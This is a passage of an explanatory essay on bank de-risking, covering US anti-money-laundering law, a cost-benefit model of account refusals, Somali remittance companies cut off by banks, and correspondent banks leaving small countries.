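# De-risking and AI gatekeepers: when avoiding blame harms the people turned away

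## What de-risking is and why refusal can be a bank's safest choice

A bank is de-risking when it ends, refuses or restricts service to a customer, or to a whole category of customers, instead of managing the risk they pose. Money-transfer companies, charities working in war zones and small foreign banks have all lost accounts this way, usually because a bank feared that one of them might be moving money for criminals or terrorists. Debanking is a broader term for closing or refusing an account for any reason.

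A gatekeeper is an organisation or automated system that decides who may use a service and takes the blame when someone it admitted misuses it. Banks are gatekeepers, and so are companies that offer AI models. Gatekeepers seldom answer for what happens to the people they turn away, or to the families and others who depended on those people for the service. Banks have worked under this arrangement for decades, and their legal duties help explain their behaviour.

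### What the law asks of a bank

In the United States these duties, known as anti-money-laundering (AML) checks, come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its many amendments. Banks must keep records of transactions, verify customers' identities, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, describes how the programme grew. A 1992 law set out its "four pillars": internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made programmes compulsory and added rules on identifying customers. In 2016 FinCEN added a fifth pillar, customer due diligence.

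A bank typically starts by checking who an applicant is and, if the applicant is a company, which people own it. It then rates the customer's risk and monitors the account for as long as it stays open, with more questions and closer monitoring for customers with higher ratings. If a payment looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. Regulators call this a "risk-based approach", and it does not require banks to drop money-transfer companies or charities as a class.

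In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from verifying a company's owners again each time it opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The proposal also specifies what a bank must find out about each owner, and a law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), lists immigration status among its subjects. The proposal would therefore make it cheaper for banks to check some business customers, but perhaps not others.

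A supervisor is the public authority that examines a gatekeeper and punishes its failures. A bank's supervisor inspects its programme, criticises what it finds and can fine the bank. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports. A month earlier, Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information during an investigation. Individuals can also be punished under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 (U.S. Congress, 2021), which bars certain violators from the boards of financial institutions and provides for the return of profits and bonuses. A bank's operator exposure is the total of these penalties, lawsuits, the cost of putting things right and bad publicity.

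### Two definitions

The 2020 Act also defines de-risking, and the Charity & Security Network, a group that lobbied for the provision, quotes the definition in full. Under it, a bank de-risks when it ends, declines to begin or limits business with a customer or a whole class of customers "rather than manage the risk associated with that relationship". The Act lists several drivers: profitability, reputational risk, a lower appetite for risk, regulatory burdens or unclear expectations, and sanctions.

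Congress ordered the Treasury to write a strategy on de-risking, which the Treasury published in April 2023. Rosenberg (2023) said in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* that Treasury staff had consulted more than three dozen banks, charities, regulators and others over a year. The strategy concentrates on small and medium-sized money-transfer and similar businesses, charities operating in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. It acknowledges the Act's definition but uses a narrower one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Treasury means banks "making wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers", and leaves out "considered, risk-based decisions".

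Suppose a shopkeeper sends part of his earnings each month to his mother, who lives in a country with an armed insurgency. An employee at his bank notices the destination and closes the account without asking him anything, although the bank keeps hundreds of other customers who send money to the same place. This is de-risking under the Act, because the bank dropped him to avoid the work of assessing him, but not under the Treasury's wording, because the bank made no decision about a category of customers.

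Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking*, an article from the humanitarian side of the argument, makes this objection and another that is probably more serious. Nearly every bank might look carefully at the same kind of customer and conclude that it cannot manage the risk. No bank would have been indiscriminate, so the Treasury's definition would not apply, but the customer would still have nowhere to go. The Treasury drew the line where it did because banks differ in what risks they are equipped to handle, and a bank that has weighed a customer properly is within its rights to decline. That is a fair account of what one bank owes one customer, but the shopkeeper's mother loses the money under either definition, so the Act's wording is more useful for counting harm to people turned away.

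### One closure letter, several possible reasons

The bank might send the shopkeeper the same letter for different reasons. It might have evidence against him, such as a run of cash deposits just below the reporting threshold that he could not explain. Closing his account would then be a refusal based on individual evidence, which AML checks are meant to make possible. The bank might dislike his politics, or an official might have pressured the bank to drop his line of business. Or the bank might not want customers of his religion or national origin, which is discrimination.

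One way to tell these refusals apart is to ask what would reverse them. A good explanation of the deposits would reverse the refusal based on evidence, while cheaper checks or a smaller threatened fine would reverse de-risking. None of these would change the decision of a bank that objected to the man's opinions or origin.

In practice, de-risking can be hard to distinguish from political pressure or discrimination. Under Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department initiative of 2013, federal agencies scrutinised banks that served payday lenders, firearms dealers and other trades they considered high-risk, and banks often responded by dropping whole lawful industries, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. To a bank, this looks like de-risking, because the threat of investigation had made the customers expensive, but to outsiders it looks like the government choosing which trades to disfavour.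 Hill (2025) told the Senate Banking Committee that, after hearings going back to 2014, people still disagreed about whether supervisors' pressure, banks' own politics or ordinary business reasons explain the closures. Discrimination and de-risking can also have similar effects. A rule against customers who send money to one country will fall mostly on people from that country, whatever the bank intended.

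Customers can rarely clear up a bank's suspicions themselves, because the law forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. In September 2026, five federal agencies reminded banks that this ban is narrower than many assume. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank can tell a customer that an account closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask where money came from, as long as it does not disclose the report or its existence.

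### The bank's sum and the public's

Consider a bank that wants only to make money and has no feelings about its customers either way. It keeps a customer if

m − c − pL > 0

and refuses otherwise. Someone who counted the gains and losses of everyone, the bank included, would keep the customer if

m − c + v − p(H − H′) > 0.

The symbols, with figures invented for illustration, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
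|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly margin the bank earns on the customer | $300 |
| c | Yearly cost of the checks | $250 |
| p | Chance in a year that the customer brings a penalty | 1 in 10,000 |
| L | Size of the penalty | $1,000,000 |
| v | Yearly benefit of the account to the customer and dependants | $600 |
| H | Harm from the crime, if it happens | $500,000 |
| H′ | Harm that happens anyway if the crime moves elsewhere | $0 |

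The bank calculates 300 − 250 − 100 = −$50, so it refuses the customer. The social sum is 300 − 250 + 600 − 50 = $600, so keeping the customer is better overall. The social sum leaves out L because a fine by itself only moves money from the bank to the government. It includes the benefit v, which the bank's sum leaves out. This benefit is only what the customer gains beyond what they could get elsewhere. If another bank would open an account for the shopkeeper the next morning, v is small and the refusal matters little.

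The bank's score is $650 lower than the social sum. The bank leaves out the $600 benefit to the shopkeeper and his mother, and the other $50 arises because the penalty is larger than the harm. If a supervisor cut the fine to match the harm exactly, the bank's score would rise to zero, and the bank would be indifferent to whether the shopkeeper stayed. With the other figures unchanged, the bank refuses anyone whose p is above 1 in 20,000, while the social sum stays positive until p reaches about 1 in 770. Between those two figures, the bank's own calculation favors refusing customers who are worth keeping.

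Charging the shopkeeper another $60 a year would make the bank's score positive and still leave him and his mother $540 better off. Banks may sometimes do this, but a bank can only price a risk it can estimate, and banks told the Treasury that they were uncertain what regulators expected of them on high-risk accounts. Much of v also belongs to people, like the mother, who are not the bank's customers and cannot offer to pay the bank more for the account.

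The sums use a single p for the chance of a crime and the chance of a penalty, which assumes that supervisors catch every crime. If they catch only one in ten, a customer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a penalty has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a crime. The expected harm then rises to $500 and the social sum falls to +$150, which still favours keeping him, but by much less.

### Three causes that look alike

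The bank in the example is what economists call risk-neutral, because it values a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million at exactly $100, the average loss. It refuses such customers because it would predictably lose money on them. With 100,000 of them, it could expect about ten penalties a year, costing $10 million, against $5 million left over from margins after checks. Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) quotes banks interviewed for the 2023 strategy as taking a "risk-averse approach" to certain customers, but a bank can refuse customers without being risk-averse in the economist's sense.

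True risk aversion means giving up some expected profit to avoid uncertainty. If the penalty were ten times larger and ten times less likely, the bank in the example would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million. Its average loss would still be $100, so its decision would not change. A risk-averse bank would be more reluctant, and might turn away a customer even when it expected a small profit. A small bank that one large fine could close has reason to behave this way, as does a compliance officer whose career is at stake, even if the bank could absorb the fine. Capping or insuring the worst loss would help in these cases.

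In the worked example, the bank refuses the shopkeeper because it can be punished only for keeping him. Keeping him costs the bank $50 on average, and turning him away costs it nothing. If the bank were charged $60 for wrongful refusal, it would keep him, even with the same attitude to risk.

Some customers lose the bank money even if it is never fined. If m is $200 instead of $300, the bank loses $50 a year on the account, and abolishing fines would not give it a reason to keep the customer. The social sum is still +$500, so serving the customer is worthwhile for society, but getting the bank to do it would require cheaper checks or a subsidy.

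The Treasury's strategy names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions. Revenue, compliance costs and the risk of enforcement all affect profitability, which is partly why the dispute over whether AML rules or profits drive closures is so hard to settle. Rosenberg granted that compliance costs influence profitability, and Davis Polk complains that the strategy plays down both those costs and the risk of enforcement. Just Security points to revenue, noting that large money-transfer companies tend to keep their accounts while small ones lose them, even when the small ones are impeccably transparent. This pattern would make sense if much of the cost of checking a company is the same whatever its size.

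### Who answers for a mistake

Banks learn what a penalty might cost them partly from their examiners, whose own incentives are lopsided. An examiner who approves a bank's controls shortly before the bank is found to have served a launderer has to explain that approval, but no one asks for an explanation when the examiner's questions lead the bank to close fifty lawful accounts. According to Just Security, individual examiners face negative consequences when banks facilitate illicit conduct and "none when they restrict or terminate services".

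Many banks have alleged that examiners sometimes told them outright to avoid money-transfer companies, charities and foreign banks. The banking agencies denied for years that their examiners played any part in de-risking, and the Treasury backed them. But examiners can contribute to de-risking without discouraging any account. The agencies acknowledge that examiners often concentrate their questions on these accounts. Every question takes staff time, which raises c, and reminds managers of what could go wrong. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, says that examiners also require banks to label certain accounts, sectors or countries "high risk", and that the label brings heavy and continuing work. The group has an interest in lighter examination, but its complaint is harder to dismiss now that the Treasury, in its own strategy, treats examination as one of the drivers of de-risking.

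The "risk-based" standard is hard to apply, and Money Laundering News, a blog by lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argues that its vagueness invites examiners to judge in hindsight, finding a decision insufficiently risk-based because it turned out badly. The blog sees a sign of the same pressure in suspicious activity reports. Financial institutions file more than four million a year, useful or not, and no one has faced enforcement for filing too many. American Banker reported that regulators urged banks not to close accounts even while their examiners were putting pressure on them. But the government lacked the authority to make a bank keep a particular customer. An executive order on fair banking has since added some pressure against closures it treats as political or unlawful.

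In the 2020 Act, Congress tried to correct the imbalance, mostly with information. Federal examiners must attend yearly training that covers "de-risking and the effect of de-risking on the provision of financial services", and the Treasury had to review formal and informal feedback from examiners that may have led to de-risking. A trained examiner knows more about the shopkeeper but is still no worse off when the shopkeeper loses his account.

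In one situation the Act goes further and removes the penalty. If a law enforcement agency asks a bank in writing to keep an account open, perhaps so that investigators can keep watching it, the bank is not liable for doing so within the terms of the request, and no agency may act against it solely for that reason. The protection ends on a stated date, and the bank must still report suspicious activity. The Act has no similar protection for a bank that keeps a lawful money-transfer company as a customer after careful checks.

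How large pL is for an honest bank is debatable. UBS was penalised for wilful violations and Swedbank for a lack of candour, and neither looks much like a bank that ran its checks and was fooled by one customer. Rules that the federal banking agencies and FinCEN proposed in 2026 would shift the focus further towards serious failures. According to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Reserve's version would have supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and leave isolated or technical ones alone. If banks came to believe that, p would fall for the shopkeeper, and the bank's expected return from serving the shopkeeper could turn positive even if fines stayed the same size. But banks would have to believe that their own examiners would act this way, and Davis Polk reports a gap between official statements about high-risk customers and what banks think examiners expect.

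### When refusal is right

The social sum supports refusal when a crime is likely, the harm would be great and the criminal could not use another channel. If p in the example rises to 1 in 100, the expected harm becomes $5,000 and the sum becomes −$4,350, so the bank is right to refuse. Some customers whom banks have dropped may fit this description. Terrorist groups and people under sanctions are known to have used money-transfer businesses, charities and small foreign banks. How far such cases justify suspicion of everyone else in the category is a separate question, and the Treasury rates most charities as low risk.

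Displacement, the movement of refused activity to another channel, can reverse the answer. If p stays at 1 in 100 but $450,000 of the $500,000 harm would happen anyway through another channel, refusal prevents only $50,000 of harm, or $500 on average, and the sum is +$150. The 2020 Act, as quoted in CUInsight's *Compliance*, includes a warning that exclusion can "drive money into less transparent, shadow channels" such as carried cash and unlicensed remitters. Investigators have less evidence to work with in those channels, so H′ could even exceed H. Still, a bank should be slow to use displacement as an excuse for keeping launderers. H′ is low partly because most banks refuse them, and if each bank kept its launderers on the grounds that another bank would take them, other banks would in fact be taking them.

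The bank's calculation can also lead it to keep clients who do more harm than good. Suppose a rich client brings in $40,000 a year, costs $5,000 to check, and has a 1 in 50 chance of committing a crime that does $3 million of harm and leads to the same $1 million fine. The bank expects to make $15,000, so it keeps the client. If the crime cannot move elsewhere, and ignoring any benefit to the client, the expected result for society is a loss of $25,000. Just Security remarks that large-scale financial criminals may find banks competing for their business, and this example shows how that can happen even when nobody at the bank wants to help a criminal. Doubling the fine to $2 million would make this client unprofitable, but the bank would also start turning away people like the shopkeeper at a risk of 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

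## Somali money-transfer companies and aid charities cut off by banks

In December 2011 a bank was dropping the companies that many Somali-Americans in Minneapolis used to send money to East Africa. These customers were in much the same position as the shopkeeper, although no bank had refused them in person. The companies, often called hawalas, take cash in one country and have an agent pay the same sum to a relative in another. Company and agent keep a running ledger of what they owe each other, and every so often one of them has to settle it by moving a large sum abroad. A company can do that by wire if it has a bank account, but otherwise it has to get the money there some other way.

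### The last bank in Minneapolis

According to KIOS's *U.S. Somalis Lose Only Means Of Sending Cash Home* (2011), Sunrise Community Banks, a family-owned local bank, took on the Somali companies in 2008 at the community's request and soon became the only American bank legally sending money to Somalia. Prosecutors then won convictions against two Somali-American women in Minnesota for sending money to al-Shabaab, a militant group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The sum was $8,600, according to Sahan Journal. Sunrise searched its own records for illicit transfers and found none, but its president, David Reiling, was not reassured. The women had not been on any list that would have made the bank's systems flag them, so Sunrise probably would not have stopped them if they had used it.

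Sunrise said it would close the accounts at the end of the year and asked the government for protection from prosecution. MPR News' *Money-transfer services to Somalia close down today* (2011) reported that fifteen companies stopped sending money on 29 December. CBS News spoke to Abdirahim Hersi, who sent $500 a month to his mother, daughter and siblings in a refugee camp in Kenya. He had come to the counter with the money and found that transfers had already stopped. Somalia was suffering a famine that killed more than 250,000 people, and Western Union and MoneyGram did not operate there, a World Bank blog post noted.

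Somali-Americans warned that the closures would make the famine worse. According to Just Security, the Treasury replied that it had no power to make a bank keep a customer, and that no agency had required or wanted the closures. The reply did not give Sunrise the legal protection it had asked for. After Minnesota politicians complained, a few shops reopened with a limit of $500 per transfer, according to the Charity & Security Network. The cap limits the harm one transfer can do without turning the sender away, although a supporter of al-Shabaab could still send $8,600 in eighteen transfers.

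### Barclays and Merchants

In May 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest money-transfer company serving Somalis, and many of its competitors that it would close their accounts. The Center for Global Development's *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (2015) counts more than 140 British companies affected, while Hiiraan Online reports about 250 others besides Dahabshiil. Dahabshiil had banked with Barclays for 15 years and said its controls were robust. In reply to a petition, Barclays said it "could be punished by our regulators and potentially fined", as quoted in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. According to African Arguments' *Last Chance to Save the Remittance Lifeline*, none of the Somali companies leaving Barclays had found equivalent banking elsewhere by the deadline that autumn.

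Dahabshiil sued under competition law, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep serving the company until trial, as Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) reports. The judge left the questions of dominance and abuse for the trial, and thought it unclear whether Barclays could justify its withdrawal as a proportionate way to cut its risk, according to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013). The two sides settled before trial in April 2014, reportedly without any payment, and Barclays kept the account open while Dahabshiil looked for a replacement.

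The lawsuit let Dahabshiil keep its account for most of another year, but the company still had to leave the bank. Few others could use this remedy, because an abuse-of-dominance claim requires a dominant bank. It would do little for a company that ten mid-sized banks had separately turned down.

In the United States, much of the Somali money-transfer business had moved to Merchants Bank of California, which then announced that it would close its Somali accounts by 6 February 2015. Oxfam's Scott Paul told MPR News that Merchants held most such accounts (*Cash transfers to Somalia threatened, again*, 2015). He also told American Banker that the few other banks still willing to help would take only small volumes.

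### From wires to suitcases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, later interviewed four companies that served Somalia. According to GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), all four had lost bank accounts, two had lost every corporate account, and all four were moving money outside the banks. Couriers flew cash to the United Arab Emirates, where a clearing house could pass the funds on to Somalia. The account closures had displaced lawful business. Carrying the cash is also lawful if the courier declares anything above $10,000.

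The added costs fell first on the companies. One that served Haiti, where agents had also lost accounts, told GAO that couriers and armoured trucks had raised its monthly bill for moving money from about $15,000 to $90,000. Most of the companies said they had absorbed such costs or raised their fees only slightly. But some Somali senders disliked having to pay in cash and worried about carrying it to the shop.

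It is harder to establish what families in Somalia lost. Treasury officials, citing World Bank estimates, told GAO that closures had not reduced remittances to fragile countries. But Somalia had the worst closures, and the World Bank published no such estimate for it, according to a footnote in GAO's report. Senders said they could still get money through, which suggests that couriers replaced much of what the banks had carried. None of this evidence covers the weeks between one channel closing and the next opening. Hersi's family was already running out of December's money when his transfer failed. About half of Somalia's people lived on less than $1.90 a day. Oxfam estimated that remittances brought in $1.3 billion in 2015, $215 million of it from the United States. Official aid that year was also about $1.3 billion.

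The authorities may also have lost track of the money. Couriers do not have to say on the customs form whether their cash is remittances, and they may list the Emirates as its destination when it is going to Somalia. GAO told the Treasury to find out how much this mattered. In August 2018 the Treasury concluded that it could monitor the couriers' money about as well as bank transfers. The companies still had to register, run AML programmes and keep records, and officials lost track of the money at foreign exchange houses whether it arrived by courier or by bank transfer. This conclusion weakens the argument that account closures keep investigators from tracking the money, though the Treasury was assessing its own performance.

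FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026) requires banks and money-transfer companies in the two counties around Minneapolis and St Paul to report details of transfers abroad of $3,000 or more. It renews an order from earlier in the year and runs until 6 February 2027. A company that settles through a ledger with foreign hawala brokers must also say whether it uses cash couriers. This suggests that FinCEN lacked a reliable record of who was using couriers. It does not show that couriers are harder to monitor than wire transfers, because the order covers banks as well.

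Couriers still carry large amounts of cash. When the pandemic grounded flights in 2020, some Minnesota money-transfer companies closed and others lost much of their revenue, Sahan Journal found. The trade has grown since then. Homeland Security officials told Just the News that passengers left Minneapolis with $342 million in their luggage in 2024 and $349 million in 2025. The officials attributed most of the cash to a small number of Somali couriers bound for Dubai. Alpha News, which carried the same report, added that the couriers had legally declared it.

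Officials suspect that some of the money is stolen. The U.S. Treasury's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred Outside* (2026) describes fraud against Minnesota benefit programmes that may have cost the state billions, with part of the proceeds laundered overseas. In January 2026 FinCEN began investigating four Minnesota money-services businesses, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN actions in Minnesota reflect shifting approach to enforcement*. Unnamed counterterrorism sources also claim that millions of dollars reached al-Shabaab, according to the Washington Examiner's *Minneapolis airport still flying millions in cash possibly tied to terrorism*. Truthdig's *Feds Making It Harder for Immigrants to Send Money to Family* calls the allegation unsubstantiated and quotes a Somali-American who rejects it. The airport totals do not separate wages from stolen money,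 so they cannot settle the question.

Somali money-transfer companies carry cash in suitcases partly because banks closed their accounts, and this looks suspicious. A bank considering taking them back in 2026 would find federal investigations, an extra reporting duty and a Senate bill aimed at Somali couriers. It would arguably have more reason to refuse them than Sunrise had in 2011.

### How many companies lost their banks

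At the request of the G20 governments, the World Bank studied how common such closures were, using an online survey of governments, banks and money-transfer companies in G20 countries between May and August 2015. In its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015), 23 of 82 money-transfer companies that replied (28%) said they lacked complete access to a bank account, and 37 (45%) said their agents did. Both figures are often cited in this debate. Just Security gives the second as the share of agents without banking, but the survey counted companies, so a company with thousands of agents counted once.

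Of the 23 companies that lost their banks, 17 carried on by sending money through other companies, moving cash or using personal bank accounts. The other six could not operate regularly.

The World Bank sent 501 invitations to companies, and 16.4% responded. Banks sent 25 replies to 3,000 invitations, a rate of 0.8%, and the World Bank treats their answers as statistically insignificant. The survey could overstate account closures among companies because those that had lost accounts had more reason to reply, or understate them because those that had gone out of business could not reply. The trend may be a little more reliable because it compares the same companies, of which 67% reported no closures in 2010 and 42% in 2014.

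Large companies reported closures at least as often as small ones. High revenue may still protect a company, because a large one may have dozens of accounts and can lose one while keeping others. According to the survey's price data, the amount customers paid to send money to Somalia had risen over the previous year in Britain and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. The World Bank cautioned that closures might not be the cause.

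### Charities and delayed payments

Banks are also suspicious of aid charities because the charities work in places where armed groups operate. The Center for Global Development reports that HSBC closed the accounts of several non-profit organisations, including a think tank that received British government money for work to prevent terrorism. The bank said only that the organisation "fell outside the bank's risk appetite".

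In 2020, 62.5% of non-profits faced obstacles in getting financial services, according to Just Security, though an obstacle can be much less serious than losing an account. Delayed transfers are a more common problem for charities than account closures, probably because a charity has only a few accounts but makes many payments, and a payment to a country like Somalia may pass through several banks. Any of them can hold it while an employee asks who the recipient is and what the money is for. Holding a payment also lets a bank put off a decision without losing the customer. If the money was meant to buy food during a famine, a long delay can do as much damage as a refusal, but it will not appear in any count of closed accounts.

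Evidence is thinner for charities than for money-transfer companies. GAO looked at banking problems in 18 American-funded aid projects in Somalia, Syria, Haiti and Kenya, a sample too small to generalise from. It recommended that the US aid agency collect information on such problems from its partners. In a follow-up to its 2015 report, the Center for Global Development found that many non-profits still had trouble opening and keeping bank accounts, and called for a statistically robust survey of European non-profits.

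By 2023 governments had also loosened some of the sanctions rules. The UN Security Council adopted a global exemption for humanitarian work, and the Treasury followed with a general licence covering aid, peace building and similar activities. According to Just Security, these changes should help charities argue their case to banks but won't guarantee them an account. An exemption makes a payment lawful, but the bank must still check that the payment qualifies, and it may earn too little from a charity to cover the staff time.

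### Were the banks right to be afraid?

Banks had reason to worry about Somalia. Treasury officials told GAO that some Somali money-transfer companies had moved money to help al-Shabaab, and that the country had lacked a functioning government for about 20 years. An American bank could not rely on a competent local supervisor to check the agents paying out the money. Some banks said they could not verify who received transfers like these or what individual payments were for. One very large bank singled out Somalia because it had no real banking infrastructure.

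The Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington research group, accepted in a report that sending money to Somalia was risky for banks but called the risks "neither unique nor insurmountable". The record of penalties partly supports this view. Around the time of the Sunrise closures, the Charity & Security Network wrote that the government had never taken enforcement action against a financial institution for carrying these transfers. In the World Bank's survey, only two of 13 governments knew of a bank that had faced enforcement over its dealings with money-transfer companies. But this evidence is limited, because most banks had already stopped serving the Somali trade and so could not be fined for it.

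Reiling's worry is harder to answer because screening names against a list will not catch someone who has never been on one, so no amount of care would have brought Sunrise's risk to zero. Whether refusal is justified therefore depends on how much crime gets through. The $8,600 in the Minnesota case is about 0.004% of what Oxfam estimated Americans sent to Somalia in 2015, and cutting off everyone to stop transfers on that scale would do more harm than good. If the recent claims of millions reaching al-Shabaab are true, the case for refusing is much stronger, although the money allegedly moved through hawalas that banks had largely abandoned.

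### When nearly every bank refuses

The Somali companies are Just Security's main example of customers left with nowhere to go, even if each bank's refusal was defensible. The first bank to leave does little harm, because its customers can go to another. Each departure pushes more of the trade onto the remaining banks and makes them more conspicuous to examiners. Sunrise and later Merchants ended up handling much of the country's Somali business, which brought in little revenue for the risk. Their reasons for leaving were no worse than those of the banks that had left earlier, but their departures did far more damage.

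A bank that resumed service alone would face the same problem, since it would attract all the business at once. The local congressman, Keith Ellison, said in 2011 that the welfare of millions of people should not depend on one bank president in Minnesota. Just Security concludes that the government's responsibility is greatest where banks have carefully assessed the risk and found it unmanageable, because better judgement by the banks will not restore the service.

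### Proposals to share the risk

Under some proposals, the government would promise not to punish careful banks. Sunrise wanted a waiver like those international aid organisations receive. Several money-transfer companies, a very large bank and a credit union suggested to GAO that banks be immune from enforcement if they had carried out a specified level of checks. Just Security favours wider use of "comfort" and "no-action" letters, in which an agency gives a bank written reassurance about a transaction.

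Other proposals would have the state move the money itself, through the Federal Reserve's payment services or, for government-funded aid, through embassies. There is some precedent, since the Federal Reserve once sent funds to North Korea in support of nuclear diplomacy. But its ordinary services would need to change. Its international payment service reached 25 countries when GAO reported, and Somalia was not among them.

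Treasury officials opposed both approaches. They preferred market solutions to having the government take on the risk, and feared that criminals would exploit any immunity. They also declined to issue more detailed guidance because they thought it would reduce compliance to ticking boxes.

If the state carries the money, taxpayers pay when something goes wrong. Giving banks immunity instead would cost the government little, but banks would have less reason to check their customers carefully, and a launderer who knows the required checks can prepare for them. Tying immunity to the quality of a bank's checks and capping the size of each transfer, as the Minnesota shops did, would reduce these risks. Congress already granted a narrow form of immunity in the 2020 Act, which protects banks that keep an account open at investigators' written request.

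The loophole objection also depends on the alternative. The Somali companies mostly had no private banking channel, and a protected one would at least leave a record of transfers at the bank, even if it looks lax compared with a well-run private one. If the Treasury was right in 2018 that it could watch couriers almost as well as bank transfers, investigators would gain little, and the case for sharing risk would rest mainly on safer and more dependable transfers for families.

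Five banks in the World Bank's survey had stopped serving money-transfer companies and said they would resume if supervision of the companies improved and regulators explained how to manage the risk. To improve supervision in Somalia, the Treasury began helping the central bank train its examiners in 2015, but Treasury officials told GAO that they saw no feasible short-term solution. In November 2026 Somalia still had only one foreign bank branch, which belongs to a Turkish state-owned bank, according to WardheerNews' *Ziraat Katılım, Turkish Banks, and the Limits of Regulatory Oversight in Somalia* (2026).

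## International banks leaving small and poor countries

Banks also close the accounts of other banks. A small bank in Samoa or in Bosnia and Herzegovina usually has no branch in New York, so it sends and receives its customers' international payments through an account at a large foreign bank. Bankers call the large bank the correspondent and the small one the respondent. When a correspondent closes the account, all of the respondent's customers can lose access to international payments at the same time, although the correspondent has never assessed any of them.

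### A payment from Chicago to Sarajevo

Suppose a shop in Chicago buys $20,000 worth of tables from a furniture maker in Sarajevo. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, so they need a bank in between. The shop's bank takes $20,000 from the shop's account and sends it through the American payment system to a large bank in New York, where the Sarajevo bank keeps a dollar account. The New York bank adds $20,000 to that account and tells the Sarajevo bank who the money is for. The Sarajevo bank then credits the furniture maker in local currency and keeps the dollars for customers who need to pay for imports.

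Correspondents also help when the buyer and seller do not trust each other. With a letter of credit, the shop's bank promises to pay once the furniture maker proves he has shipped the tables.

The New York bank has never met the furniture maker and relies on the Sarajevo bank to vet him. If he turns out to be selling on behalf of a company under sanctions, American prosecutors may pursue the New York bank. In *Blame Game*, a chapter on the politics of correspondent banking, Nance and Tsingou recount banks' complaints that examiners expected them to know their customers' customers.

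If the New York bank closes the account, the Sarajevo bank loses its direct access to dollars. It can look for another correspondent or send payments through a third bank that still has one, which adds a fee and another set of checks. It may have few banks to ask, since the five largest American banks hold 92% of US trade finance claims.

### Fewer relationships, more payments

The number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about 30% between 2011 and 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). Over the same period the number of payments passing through them rose by 61% and their total value by 37%. The South Pacific lost about 60% of its active correspondents, twice the global rate. Its countries fared as follows from 2011 to 2022, with the largest loss of relationships first:

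| Country | Correspondent relationships | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | −78% | +74% | +149% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| Solomon Islands | −57% | +30% | +641% |
| Papua New Guinea | −56% | +126% | −26% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |

The share of relationships a country has lost is a poor guide to the damage. Losing a dozen little-used relationships may hardly affect a country, but a local bank that loses its only dollar account is in serious difficulty. Timor-Leste lost the largest share in the table, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw no pressure on its banks in 2022. Fiji has also had little trouble, partly because most of its banks are large foreign ones, which can often reach the major currencies through a parent company. Tonga lost the smallest share, but two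 of its small banks had recently lost their dollar accounts.

In 2023 the Reserve Bank of Australia judged that the Pacific had coped so far, although the remaining services were stretched and had become more expensive. Remittances to the islands had grown, and the cost of sending them had slowly fallen. There were also anecdotal reports of money-transfer companies sending cash to the Pacific, as the Somali companies had done, and the bank cites a 2022 news story about $2.7 million that arrived in a backpack. The Pacific Islands Forum, which represents the region's governments, is more pessimistic in its *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project*. It describes the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low" and believes the whole Pacific financial system is at risk.

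Payment totals can rise while some businesses lose their foreign customers, because a few large transfers can outweigh many small ones. *Correspondent banking relationships and trade*, a brief from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, warns that the decline in these relationships makes it harder for the poorest, landlocked and small island countries to trade. Researchers would need to follow individual firms to measure how much harder, as four economists have done in Europe.

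### The BNP Paribas fine

In June 2014 American authorities fined BNP Paribas, a French bank and an important correspondent, $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in December 2012, and BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for its legal costs. The Justice Department made clear that it could prosecute a transaction anywhere in the world if it threatened the integrity of the American financial system.

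*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) treats the fine as a turning point. In the bank's sum, it raised L, the penalty a correspondent risked. It also raised c, because banks hired more compliance staff to avoid similar fines. Correspondent banking had thin margins and had carried little risk, but now the risk looked high.

The fine also makes it easier to measure the harm done when banks leave. Banks may leave a country because its economy is already weakening, in which case its exports would have fallen anyway. But the United States fined the French bank over its dealings with Sudan, Cuba and Iran, which had nothing to do with Bosnian exporters. If correspondent banks stopped serving Bosnian banks because of the fine, a later fall in Bosnian exports is more likely to be a result of their leaving.

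### What happened to exporters

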